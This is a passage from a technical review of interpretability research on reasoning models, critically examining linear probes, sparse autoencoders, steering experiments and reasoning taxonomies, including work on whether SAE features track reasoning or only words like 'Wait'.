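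The capacity for a node rose sharply just before the model wrote that node's result, then fell back to near its baseline. It rose again, though less, when the model used the value to work out the parent node. The same pattern appeared in two other models and in a more natural task, in which the model read a paragraph about an applicant and decided whether the person met a set of criteria.

The first peak is not surprising. The model is about to write "True" or "False", and weighted sums of its last activation determine which, so the two cases must be linearly separable by then. The second peak could be just as unsurprising, because the model normally restates the earlier values when it writes out the parent's logic. To rule this out, Chun and colleagues had the model write asterisks in place of the logic, and the second peak remained.

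Another possible explanation is that activations that separate the parent's values also partly separate its inputs' values, since A must be true whenever "A and B" is true. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the directions for the left and right inputs pointed slightly away from each other, and they should point the same way if both merely reflected the parent. Measuring capacity only at exclusive-or nodes would be a cleaner test, because the value of an exclusive-or is uncorrelated with either input when the inputs are independent and each is true half the time.

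Trained probes stayed above 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two nodes, even though the capacity had dropped to near its baseline. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains the value but no longer keeps it ready for use. Some of this contrast may come from how the two measures are scaled, because the separation between true and false cases can shrink by more than half with little change in accuracy. Suppose the two cases form bell curves along some direction. If their centres are ten standard deviations apart, the best boundary is practically always right. At four standard deviations, it is still right 97.7% of the time.

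The directions themselves are better evidence that the encoding changes. The direction that separates true from false while the model solves a node is mostly orthogonal to the one that separates them when the model later recalls that node. A probe trained during solving should therefore fail during recall, even though the value is linearly readable at both points. At least for this kind of task, a concept's direction may be specific to a particular point in the trace.

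### Recognising what a step does

Researchers also want to probe for properties that are less clearly defined than the truth value of a logical expression, such as the kind of reasoning in a step. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight categories of reasoning, including recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled passages in traces on mathematical and theorem-based questions, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 84 passages.

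The researchers reduced the activations to 128 principal components and found a direction for each category. On held-out passages from Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier using only the words and 0.718 for one using only the passage's position in the trace. Wording and position therefore explain much of the result, but apparently not all. Using the activations also gave an AUROC of 0.919 on passages that contained vocabulary typical of a different category. In the middle layers, even common words such as "so" and "the" had different activations depending on the kind of passage they were in.

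However, the words-only classifier counted words and ignored their order. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good reader should be able to recover most of them from the text alone. A fairer baseline would be a separate language model that reads the same passages. If it matched 0.937, the activations might reflect only what the text means, and we would not need to suppose that the model switches between eight internal operations. The paper also found that probes recognised the category almost as well in passages with factual errors (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971), which fits this explanation because a passage containing a wrong sum is still recognisable as arithmetic.

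In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues blocked attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the signal for the passage's category, so the signal depends on the preceding context. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the signal. That would take a steering experiment, which they leave to future work.

### Perfect accuracy from the choice of dataset

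Probes for reasoning can fail much more badly when each category comes from a different source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 problems for each of three types of reasoning. The deductive problems came from LogiQA, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge (science questions) and the abductive ones from αNLI, where the task is to pick the best explanation for two observations. A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy.

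Each reasoning type came from its own dataset, so a probe that only recognised the dataset would do equally well. The αNLI problems have two answer options, while the others have four. A rule based only on the number of options could get two-thirds of the problems right (the paper reports one-third, which looks like a mistake). There must be other clues too, because the probe remained almost perfect on the two datasets with four options. The researchers also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the probe could at most detect how the model represented the question.

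Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that a linear rule could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation. That conclusion is too strong, because removing what the dataset predicts subtracts each dataset's average activation. Each reasoning type has its own dataset here, so this also removes any difference between the types. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did have a direction for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest removing only what the number of options and the response length predict.

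They also tested whether the differences between the types affect the model's behaviour. On problems the model had got wrong, they steered it from one type towards another. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when they steered in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one (p = 0.286). But the experiment used at most 15 problems, so the gap is about one problem, and only a very large effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

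The study therefore does not settle whether the model has distinct modes of reasoning, but it shows that 100% accuracy in a design like this is not evidence of such modes. Jeong and colleagues' probes are much less vulnerable to this problem because their categories occur within the same traces. Sahoo and colleagues similarly recommend using different types of problems that share a format and vocabulary.

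### From high accuracy to a linear code

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the property is linearly encoded in the minimal sense. It doesn't show that the model organises its activations along a direction for that property, though people often infer this. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show why. They fed two numbers through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 output features, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. With enough random functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of that input.

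They also propose running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations. The two numbers explained 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained to report them with a penalty on large weights, compared with about 20% in the random network.

The real models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were all vision models. For simple drawings of people and animals, a linear probe on DINOv3 recovered the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations (2% in an untrained copy). Using a slightly different set of activations, they also trained the probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, and the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. They place such models somewhere between a random network and one organised around the positions.

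The reverse test seems too strict for language models. If an activation is the sum of a thousand equally strong features, each accounts for 0.1% of the variance, even though each has its own direction. Transfer to new problems is more informative. Jeong and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions not used for training. This makes it less likely that the probes learned quirks of the original problems, although the wording of deduction or arithmetic may be similar across datasets.

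Even a direction that transfers well may have no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

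### From low accuracy to missing information

A failed probe rules out only the encodings it could have detected. The linear probe for agreement performed at chance even though the activation contained both results. Quadratic probes can fail in the same way. On artificial parity tasks, Lee and Kondor found that, for every N from 2 to 8, a probe of degree N was nearly perfect where one of degree N − 1 was at chance.

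A linear probe can fail even when every feature has its own direction, as Kutluozen and colleagues note. Suppose a two-dimensional activation holds at most one of three features at a time, along directions 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so any weighted sum that is zero for the second and third features is also zero for the first and can't measure its strength. A simple non-linear rule can measure it by projecting the activation onto the first direction and replacing negative values with zero.

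The information may also be at a different token. After the capacity for a node had dropped, Ministral could still use attention to retrieve the value from where it had solved the node. In the 1-to-30 example, the activation at step 6 doesn't need to contain the 25 from step 4, so a probe at step 6 could miss it even though the model could still look it up at step 7 and subtract 5.

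## Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of whole steps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels, unlike a linear probe, which can only find a property that someone has already named and labelled. The SAE learns a set of directions and approximately rebuilds each activation in a dataset from only a few of them. Researchers then read the text where each direction is active and try to work out what it represents.

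### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation h into a list of feature strengths z. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions to give an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The directions d₁ to d_m are the dictionary. Training adjusts them, along with W, b and c, to minimise the average of

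‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second, a sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. The directions normally have length one, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by combining tiny strengths with very long directions. A top-k SAE needs no penalty, since it keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

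Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for calculating, (0, 1) for doubting and (0.6, 0.8) for checking a calculation. A step has the activation (1.3, 1.5). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as 1.3 times the calculating direction plus 1.5 times the doubting direction. It can also approximate it as 1.98 times the checking direction alone, which gives (1.188, 1.584), with a squared error of about 0.02.

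Without a penalty, the exact version has the lower loss. With λ = 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, while checking alone has a loss of 0.02 + 0.198, or about 0.22. So the SAE represents the same activation as two concepts or as one, depending on λ. The result also depends on the dictionary, because an SAE with only two directions might never have learned one for checking.

### Steps instead of tokens

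Researchers usually train SAEs on the activations of single tokens, with very large dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a model with two billion parameters, or 32 for each dimension of its activations. A dictionary of that size can have separate features for individual words and word fragments. But the same word can serve different purposes in a trace. For example, "so" can introduce a plan, a calculation or a final answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore train on one activation per step.

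The size of the dictionary determines how finely the SAE divides the steps. A large dictionary might have separate features for doubting a sum and doubting the wording of the question, while a small one has a single feature for doubt. A larger dictionary isn't always better, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", can fail to activate on "lion" because a specific feature for "lion" activates instead. But a small dictionary has to use its few features for whatever accounts for the most variance, which could be the subject of the problem or the layout of the text.

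Zhang and colleagues used 2,048 features for activations with 1,536 dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues used 5 to 50, with at most three active at once. With so few features, an SAE can't rebuild activations in any detail, and it works more like a clustering method that can place a sentence in up to three groups.

### RISE and its recovery theorem

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang and colleagues present a method called RISE. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and recorded the activation at each line break between steps. They then trained SAEs, each on activations from a single layer, penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength.

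They also give a theorem on when an SAE finds the directions that the model really uses. It supposes that each activation is a sum of true directions plus a little noise, h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + ε, and makes the following assumptions:

- At most k directions are active at once.
- No two true directions have a cosine above μ in absolute value.
- k is less than c/μ for some constant c.
- Every active direction has a strength of at least α.
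- The SAE uses ReLU.

The theorem then claims that, with unlimited data, any local optimum of training recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale. (At a local optimum, no small change to the weights reduces the loss.)

The first part of the proof takes the dot product of h with each true direction. For an active direction, the result is its own strength plus or minus interference from the others. For an inactive one, it is interference alone. If the interference is small enough, a threshold separates the two cases. The proof gives the gap between them as α(1 − (2k − 1)μ) − 2σ, where σ is the maximum size of the noise. Even without noise, μ must therefore be below 1/(2k − 1). This requires a cosine below 0.2 with three active directions and below about 0.026 with 20. The condition is stricter if strengths vary, because the formula uses the minimum strength for every active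 direction, and stronger ones interfere more.

The larger gap in the argument is that the proof assumes the encoder has the ideal threshold rule, then shows that the decoder must match the true directions. Real training learns the encoder and decoder together, and both can settle on a wrong answer. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a simple example. The true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. The SAE has two features and a top-1 rule. Its first feature responds to both directions and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while its second is never active. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, so training can get stuck there.

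This is the easiest case, with directions at right angles and only one active at a time. RISE uses ReLU without a top-1 rule, so the case isn't a strict counterexample to the theorem. But Tang and colleagues also prove that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering any true feature, so a low reconstruction loss is not evidence that the SAE has recovered any.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known directions from artificial activations in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at once. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9% of them. A popular variant that limits the number of active features across a whole batch, rather than in each activation, found only three directions, although it accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data,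 the top-k SAE found 43% and three other designs found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These directions were too crowded to satisfy RISE's conditions, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they make it important to know whether real activations satisfy those conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for the extreme case where almost every activation has a single active feature. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers don't understand well whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make unique recovery possible.

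Zhang and colleagues found that the cosines and the number of active features were both within the theorem's limits. But they measured these on the directions the SAE had learned, because the true directions can't be observed. An SAE that had learned the wrong directions would also pass this check if those directions were far enough apart.

### How labels return

To interpret the 2,048 features, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step as reflection (checking earlier work and expressing uncertainty), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. They passed each step's activation through the SAE and recorded which features were most active for each label. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the features for reflection and backtracking clustered in small regions, while those for other steps were spread out. Reflection and backtracking differed only modestly.

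The groups were generally more clearly separated in later layers, as measured by silhouette scores, which compare how close each member is to the rest of its group with how close it is to the nearest other group. The published scores were rescaled across layers, so they show which layers separate the groups best but not how well any layer separates them.

The SAE learns its dictionary without labels, but GPT-5's labels determine which features count as reflection. Subtracting the average activation of the other steps from that of the steps labeled as reflection would also give a reflection direction, without an SAE. Comparing this direction with the SAE's would show what the SAE adds.

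The labels also follow the wording closely. Zhang and colleagues compared the labels from GPT-5 and two other language models with those from a list of keywords, such as "Wait" and "make sure" for reflection and "Alternatively" for backtracking. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. A feature chosen with these labels could therefore just detect the word "Wait".

A random dictionary would be another useful comparison. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions or activation patterns had to stay at or near random starting values. These did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on standard tests of how easily a language model can explain the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how precisely the features can edit what a model outputs (0.73 against 0.72). Their SAEs used single tokens and much larger dictionaries, so the result may not carry over to RISE. But among 2,048 random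 directions, some would be more active on reflection steps by chance. Using the step labels to pick out those directions and averaging them would give a vector that points somewhat towards reflection, even though the directions weren't learned.

### Steering by projection

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their features affect the model's behaviour. They excluded features strongly active for several labels, averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector w, and removed the activation's component along w at the end of every step, so that a component of 2 becomes 0. They also tried subtracting 1.5 times the component, which changes 2 to −1, and adding the component again, which changes 2 to 4.

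| Change to the component | Reflection steps on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Remove it 1.5 times over | 58.6 |
| Remove it | 73.6 |
| None | 90.5 |
| Add it again | 131.0 |
| Add 1.5 times as much | 166.9 |

(The paper's formula for the strengths has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The same vector also worked on other kinds of questions. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond, removing the component reduced reflection from 53.2 to 45.4 steps, and adding it increased reflection to 62.8 steps.

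The effect is large and consistent, but the experiment used the model's final layer, which limits what we can conclude from it. Nothing after the final layer passes information between positions, so the activation at the end of a step is used only to predict the next token, the first word of the next step. The intervention can therefore only change how steps begin, and any other change in the trace must follow from those first words. Making "Wait" less likely at the start of a step would probably also reduce reflection.

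One useful control would be to lower the probability of "Wait" and similar words directly and see whether the traces change in the same way. Another would be to steer with random directions of the same size, which the paper doesn't report doing. Repeating the experiment in a middle layer would also be more informative, because later layers and later tokens could then use the changed activation.

### Length and confidence

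Zhang and colleagues looked for two further kinds of structure. To study response length, they compared steps from responses of under 1,000 tokens with steps from responses of over 8,000. The features most active in each group formed separate clusters, most clearly in the middle and late layers. But long responses usually contain more checking and come from harder problems, so these features may represent checking or difficulty rather than length. Comparing only calculation steps from problems of similar difficulty would partly separate these explanations.

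For confidence, they used the entropy of the model's next-token prediction,

−Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one token. They added a weighted sum of all 2,048 directions to the activations and adjusted the weights to make the entropy as low as possible. The directions with the largest weights became the confidence vectors.

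Steering with a confidence vector reduced the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8, and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The first words of steps changed from "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and words typical of calculation. In a separate experiment, learning a mixture of three confidence vectors for each question while the model answered it raised accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points and reduced token use by 13.69%.

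The researchers present confidence as a new behaviour that the SAE helped discover. No one labelled steps as confident, but the researchers chose low entropy as the target. The SAE also barely restricts the search, since 2,048 directions can generally combine into any vector in 1,536 dimensions. Searching for a low-entropy vector without an SAE might have produced much the same behaviour.

### A taxonomy with a handful of features

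Venhoff and colleagues designed their SAEs to produce a short list of reasoning behaviours. They collected about 430,000 sentences from each model's answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained top-3 SAEs on the averages. They did this for nine reasoning models, with six layers and ten dictionary sizes per model.

A language model, o4-mini, named the features. For each one, it read 100 of the sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group, then wrote a title and a description. A second language model scored the resulting list in three ways:

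- **Consistency** is how accurately it could use the descriptions to tell sentences in a category from sentences outside it.
- **Completeness** is how well it thought individual sentences fitted the categories they had been given.
- **Independence** is the share of pairs of categories that it judged to have clearly different functions.

The combined score rose with dictionary size but levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. Venhoff and colleagues used between 5 and 15 categories in their later experiments.

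For the small model that RISE also studied, the categories include "Numeric Computation", "Problem Restatement" and "Reevaluation Signals". In the 1-to-30 example, "The sum is 25" would probably belong to the first and "Wait, that counts 6 twice" to the last. RISE's single label for reflection covers several of these categories, including separate ones for admitting uncertainty and for validating a result. But one of the 15 categories, "Articulating Intermediate Legal Conclusions", reflects the law questions in MMLU-Pro as much as any general way of reasoning.

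The naming procedure may make the categories look more like reasoning functions than they are. o4-mini wrote the titles under instructions to identify the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences. When a person named 15 features from the same kind of examples, without seeing the model's titles, eight titles matched fully, six matched partly and one didn't match. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the content, for example writing "Calculate physical properties" where the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas".

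The prompt also had an optional space for five example categories. Many of the published descriptions rule out the same few things (planning, hypotheses, assumptions, definitions and uncertainty), so these were probably the examples. The examples couldn't have affected which sentences the SAE grouped together, but they may well have influenced how the language model described the groups.

### Do the same features come back?

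SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce different features. To measure this, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a much smaller model. For SAEs trained on the same model, the shared fraction fell as the number of features increased.

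A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to word fragments, and removing them worsened the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones did. But the unstable features of different runs covered much of the same subspace. In the two-dimensional example above, one run's features might be the directions for calculating and doubting, while another's might be the direction for checking and one at right angles to it.

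Venhoff and colleagues trained an SAE with 15 features five times and found that, on average, 93.3% of features (14 out of 15) matched between runs. This fits the trend towards greater stability in small dictionaries. However, they also report that cosines between *different* features of the same SAE were consistently close to 1, so they stopped using cosines to measure independence.

That would make a threshold of 0.7 very easy to pass. Suppose three-quarters of each feature's squared length comes from a direction that all features share, perhaps the average activation, and the rest is unrelated. Any two features would then have a cosine of 0.75, so every pair would count as a match. The problem can't be that severe in this test, because some pairs fell below 0.7. Still, the 93.3% needs a baseline, such as the share of matches when features are paired at random. The test also used an SAE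 with 15 features at layer 16, while the published categories for that model come from an SAE with 10 features at layer 20.

### Building a hybrid model

Venhoff and colleagues start from these categories to ask what a base model lacks. In their approach, which they call constructive model diffing, they try to build a reasoning model's behaviour from the base model and a few added parts, rather than list the differences between the two models.

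The first part is a set of category vectors, one for each category in the taxonomy. They don't use the SAE's own directions, because those account for variance in the activations and may have no effect on behaviour. Training the vectors takes three steps:

1. The reasoning model answers a question and the base model reads the answer. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differs from the one that the reasoning model wrote, the two disagree.
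2. At each disagreement, the SAE takes the reasoning model's activation and returns the most active category.
3. Training adjusts that category's vector, and a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

For category c and base-model activation h, the steered activation is h + α(h, c)v_c, where v_c is the steering vector for c and α(h, c) is the steering strength. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the steered base model gives to the reasoning model's token.

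The hybrid model then writes its own answers. The base model and the reasoning model both predict each next token. If their predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, the SAE selects a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model writes the next token, steered by that category's vector. Suppose the hybrid has just written "The sum is 25". The base model would give 25 as the answer, but the reasoning model would write "Wait". The SAE might select "Reevaluation Signals", and its vector would push the base model towards checking the sum.

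Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid recovers, (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base). Their models trained with reinforcement learning are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family. The fairest comparison between an ORZ model and a distilled model is at 32 billion parameters, where the two have the same base model and similar accuracy. GSM8K and MATH-500 are the sets of school and competition math problems used in other studies above.

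| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| ORZ-32B | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The averages mentioned earlier, 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, cover all model sizes and three sets of problems. But the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%, so the 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The difference between the two groups is large with or without QwQ-32B.

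The category names may not accurately describe what the categories track. Venhoff and colleagues trained the SAE on activations averaged over sentences but apply it to single tokens. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, 82% of the interventions on MATH-500 used the category "Problem Restatement". A model mostly restates a problem at the start of its answer, so the category is unlikely to have tracked restatement at all those points.

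### How much comes from knowing where to intervene

The reasoning model helps the hybrid a lot by reading everything it writes and flagging each point where the reasoning model would have written something else. At some of those points, the base model will be about to make a mistake. If the base model gives similar probabilities to 25 and 20, almost any push away from 25 at the right moment might be enough to produce the right answer.

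Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse for the hybrid to succeed by manipulating individual tokens. In the reinforcement-learned pairs, the interventions affect only about 5 to 12% of tokens. But if 12% of tokens are flagged, the choice of positions can convey up to 0.53 bits per token, or about 260 bits over a 500-token answer, while a three-digit number takes only about 10 bits. The 260 bits are an upper limit, and the hybrid may use very little of it, but sparsity alone doesn't rule out that the reasoning model is effectively passing on answers.

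They also ran the hybrid with parts replaced, using the ORZ models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap with both models.

| Replacement | Recovered, 1.5B | Recovered, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | −8% | 28% |
| Random vectors | −28% | −13% |
| Random vectors and categories | −8% | −1% |

Positions, categories and vectors all affected recovery. With random categories but the correct positions and trained vectors, recovery was 20 to 28%. Steering at random positions removed the whole benefit in the smaller model and about two-thirds of it in the larger one.

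These losses don't measure each part's share of the recovery. For the smaller model, random positions reduced recovery by 85 percentage points and random vectors by 105, which together far exceed the original recovery of 77%. A bad replacement can itself introduce errors. Steering at a random position may spoil a token that the base model would have got right, and the vectors were trained only for points of disagreement. The 20 to 28% recovery with random categories probably understates how much the positions contribute, because a vector for the wrong category can push the model in the wrong direction.

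A better test would keep the positions but train a single vector for all of them. If this recovered most of the 77%, knowing where to intervene would account for most of the gain, and the taxonomy would be largely unnecessary. If it recovered little, the choice of behaviour would matter much more.

The lower recovery for distilled models may mean that distillation adds new reasoning behaviours, as Venhoff and colleagues suggest, or just that it moves the writing style further from the base model's. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model disagreed with its base model on 23% of tokens, compared with 12% for the reinforcement-learned model, so its hybrid had more to correct with the same small set of interventions.

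Researchers could test whether a base model can learn *when* to reason by training a classifier to choose the positions and categories from the base model's activations alone. The reasoning model would supply training examples but would not be used to generate answers. If recovery stayed near 76%, a small addition to the base model would be enough to learn the timing. Much of the hybrid's success would depend on having a better model process every token if recovery fell sharply.

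## Whether the features found track reasoning or its wording

The step "Wait, that counts 6 twice" contains both a correction and the word "Wait", and a feature that is active on it could be responding to either. The two usually occur together in real traces, so a feature that detects only the word can easily be mistaken for one that detects the correction. Telling these features apart requires testing them on sentences that have one without the other.

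| | Corrects an earlier step | Corrects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| With "Wait" | Wait, that counts 6 twice. | Wait, there are 15 multiples of 2. |
| Without "Wait" | The total includes 6 two times. | There are 15 multiples of 2. |

A word detector would be active in the top row, and a correction detector in the left column. But ordinary traces mostly contain sentences like those at the top left and bottom right, where both detectors behave the same way.

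Some researchers deliberately use wording to find reasoning features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the traces and suggest hesitation or reconsideration. They scored each of the 65,536 features in an SAE, trained on single tokens from the distilled Llama-8B model, by how much more active it was near these words than elsewhere. After reading examples for the top 200 features, they judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. But since they selected the features for being active near the ten words, that activity can't show that the features represent anything beyond the words.

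### A stable cue and everything that varies

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs favour such words even before anyone selects features. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is

h = a v + b g.

The direction v represents a cue shared by every trace, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs between traces with equivalent reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It has n coordinates, along directions at right angles to v and to each other. Each coordinate is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, so the varying part has an average squared length, or energy, of b² for any n.

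They assume that the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these n + 1 directions, so without a sparsity penalty it could rebuild h perfectly. With a penalty of λ per unit of strength, each coordinate x gets the strength z that minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|.

The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was already closer than that. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varying part loses up to λ/2 in every one of its n coordinates, and since a typical coordinate has a size of only b/√n, nearly all of them become zero when n is large. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy that survives is at most

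b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

Here u is the threshold λ/2 measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. If λ/b is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2b. In 100 dimensions, a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1b, so u is 2 and at most about 5.4% of the variation's energy remains. In 400 dimensions, u is 4 and at most about 0.007% remains. An exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2% and 0.0006%. A cue with a = b, which has as much energy as all the variation, shrinks from b to 0.8b and keeps 64% of its energy in both cases.

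For top-k SAEs, the guaranteed loss is much smaller. If K features are active in n dimensions, the surviving share is at most (K/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2). With three active features, as in Venhoff and colleagues' SAEs, this bound is 38% in 100 dimensions and 12% in 400.

The theorem depends on the number of dimensions and would apply equally to things other than words. If a model had one direction for correcting an error, active however it phrased the correction, that direction would also be stable, and the SAE would keep it as it keeps the cue. In fact, g partly represents differences in phrasing, which should not affect a feature for an operation. So the theorem explains how an SAE could keep a word and lose the reasoning if the reasoning has no stable direction of its own, but it is not evidence on whether the reasoning has one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments,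 not as a full account of how SAEs train.

Real SAEs also don't discard most of the variation in activations. Galichin and colleagues' SAE accounts for 84.2% of the variance with about 85 features active per token, though the variation that matters for reasoning could still be in the remaining 16% or so.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

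- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning traces.
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing its logic.

They used the first criterion to choose candidate features. They took 64-token passages from reasoning traces and from general web text, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's averages in the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which covered six models, several layers and two sets of traces, and in two of these they ranked the features differently. All the SAEs were trained on single tokens, and one was Galichin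 and colleagues' own.

To test the second criterion, they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active in the reasoning traces and inserted a few of them into the web text. In the simplest versions, they put three of these tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or used them to replace random words. In others, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens with the words that usually precede them. For each feature, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result from the version with the largest effect. The table gives averages over the 14 main configurations.

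| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | under 0.2 | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as 45% to 90% of candidates activating after the insertion. That range is the sum of the first three rows for the main configurations. Over all 22 configurations, it is about 43% to 96%. "Activating" is a strong word for a small effect. If activations follow bell curves and d is 0.2, a passage with the inserted tokens has a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The large effects are more persuasive, and a little under half of the candidates show them.

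In one configuration, the insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. A few very strong responses may therefore account for much of the match in the means. However, of the main configurations, this was the one in which the fewest features responded to the insertion.

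Even a large effect does not prove that a feature represents only a word. "Wait" usually signals that the writer is reconsidering something, and a model that reads it in a web page may well represent that, in which case a genuine feature for doubt would also become active. The second criterion excludes such a feature by definition, which is reasonable for detecting false positives but strict as a test of what the feature represents.

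Ma and colleagues' method of choosing candidates also favoured features for topic and style, because mathematical traces differ from web pages in much more than reasoning. When they compared the top 100 features for the two sets of traces in the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 were on both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should usually have been on both, so many of the candidates probably reflected the particular dataset. Sahoo and colleagues' probes had a similar problem, since each type of reasoning came from its own dataset.

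### Counterexamples and paraphrases

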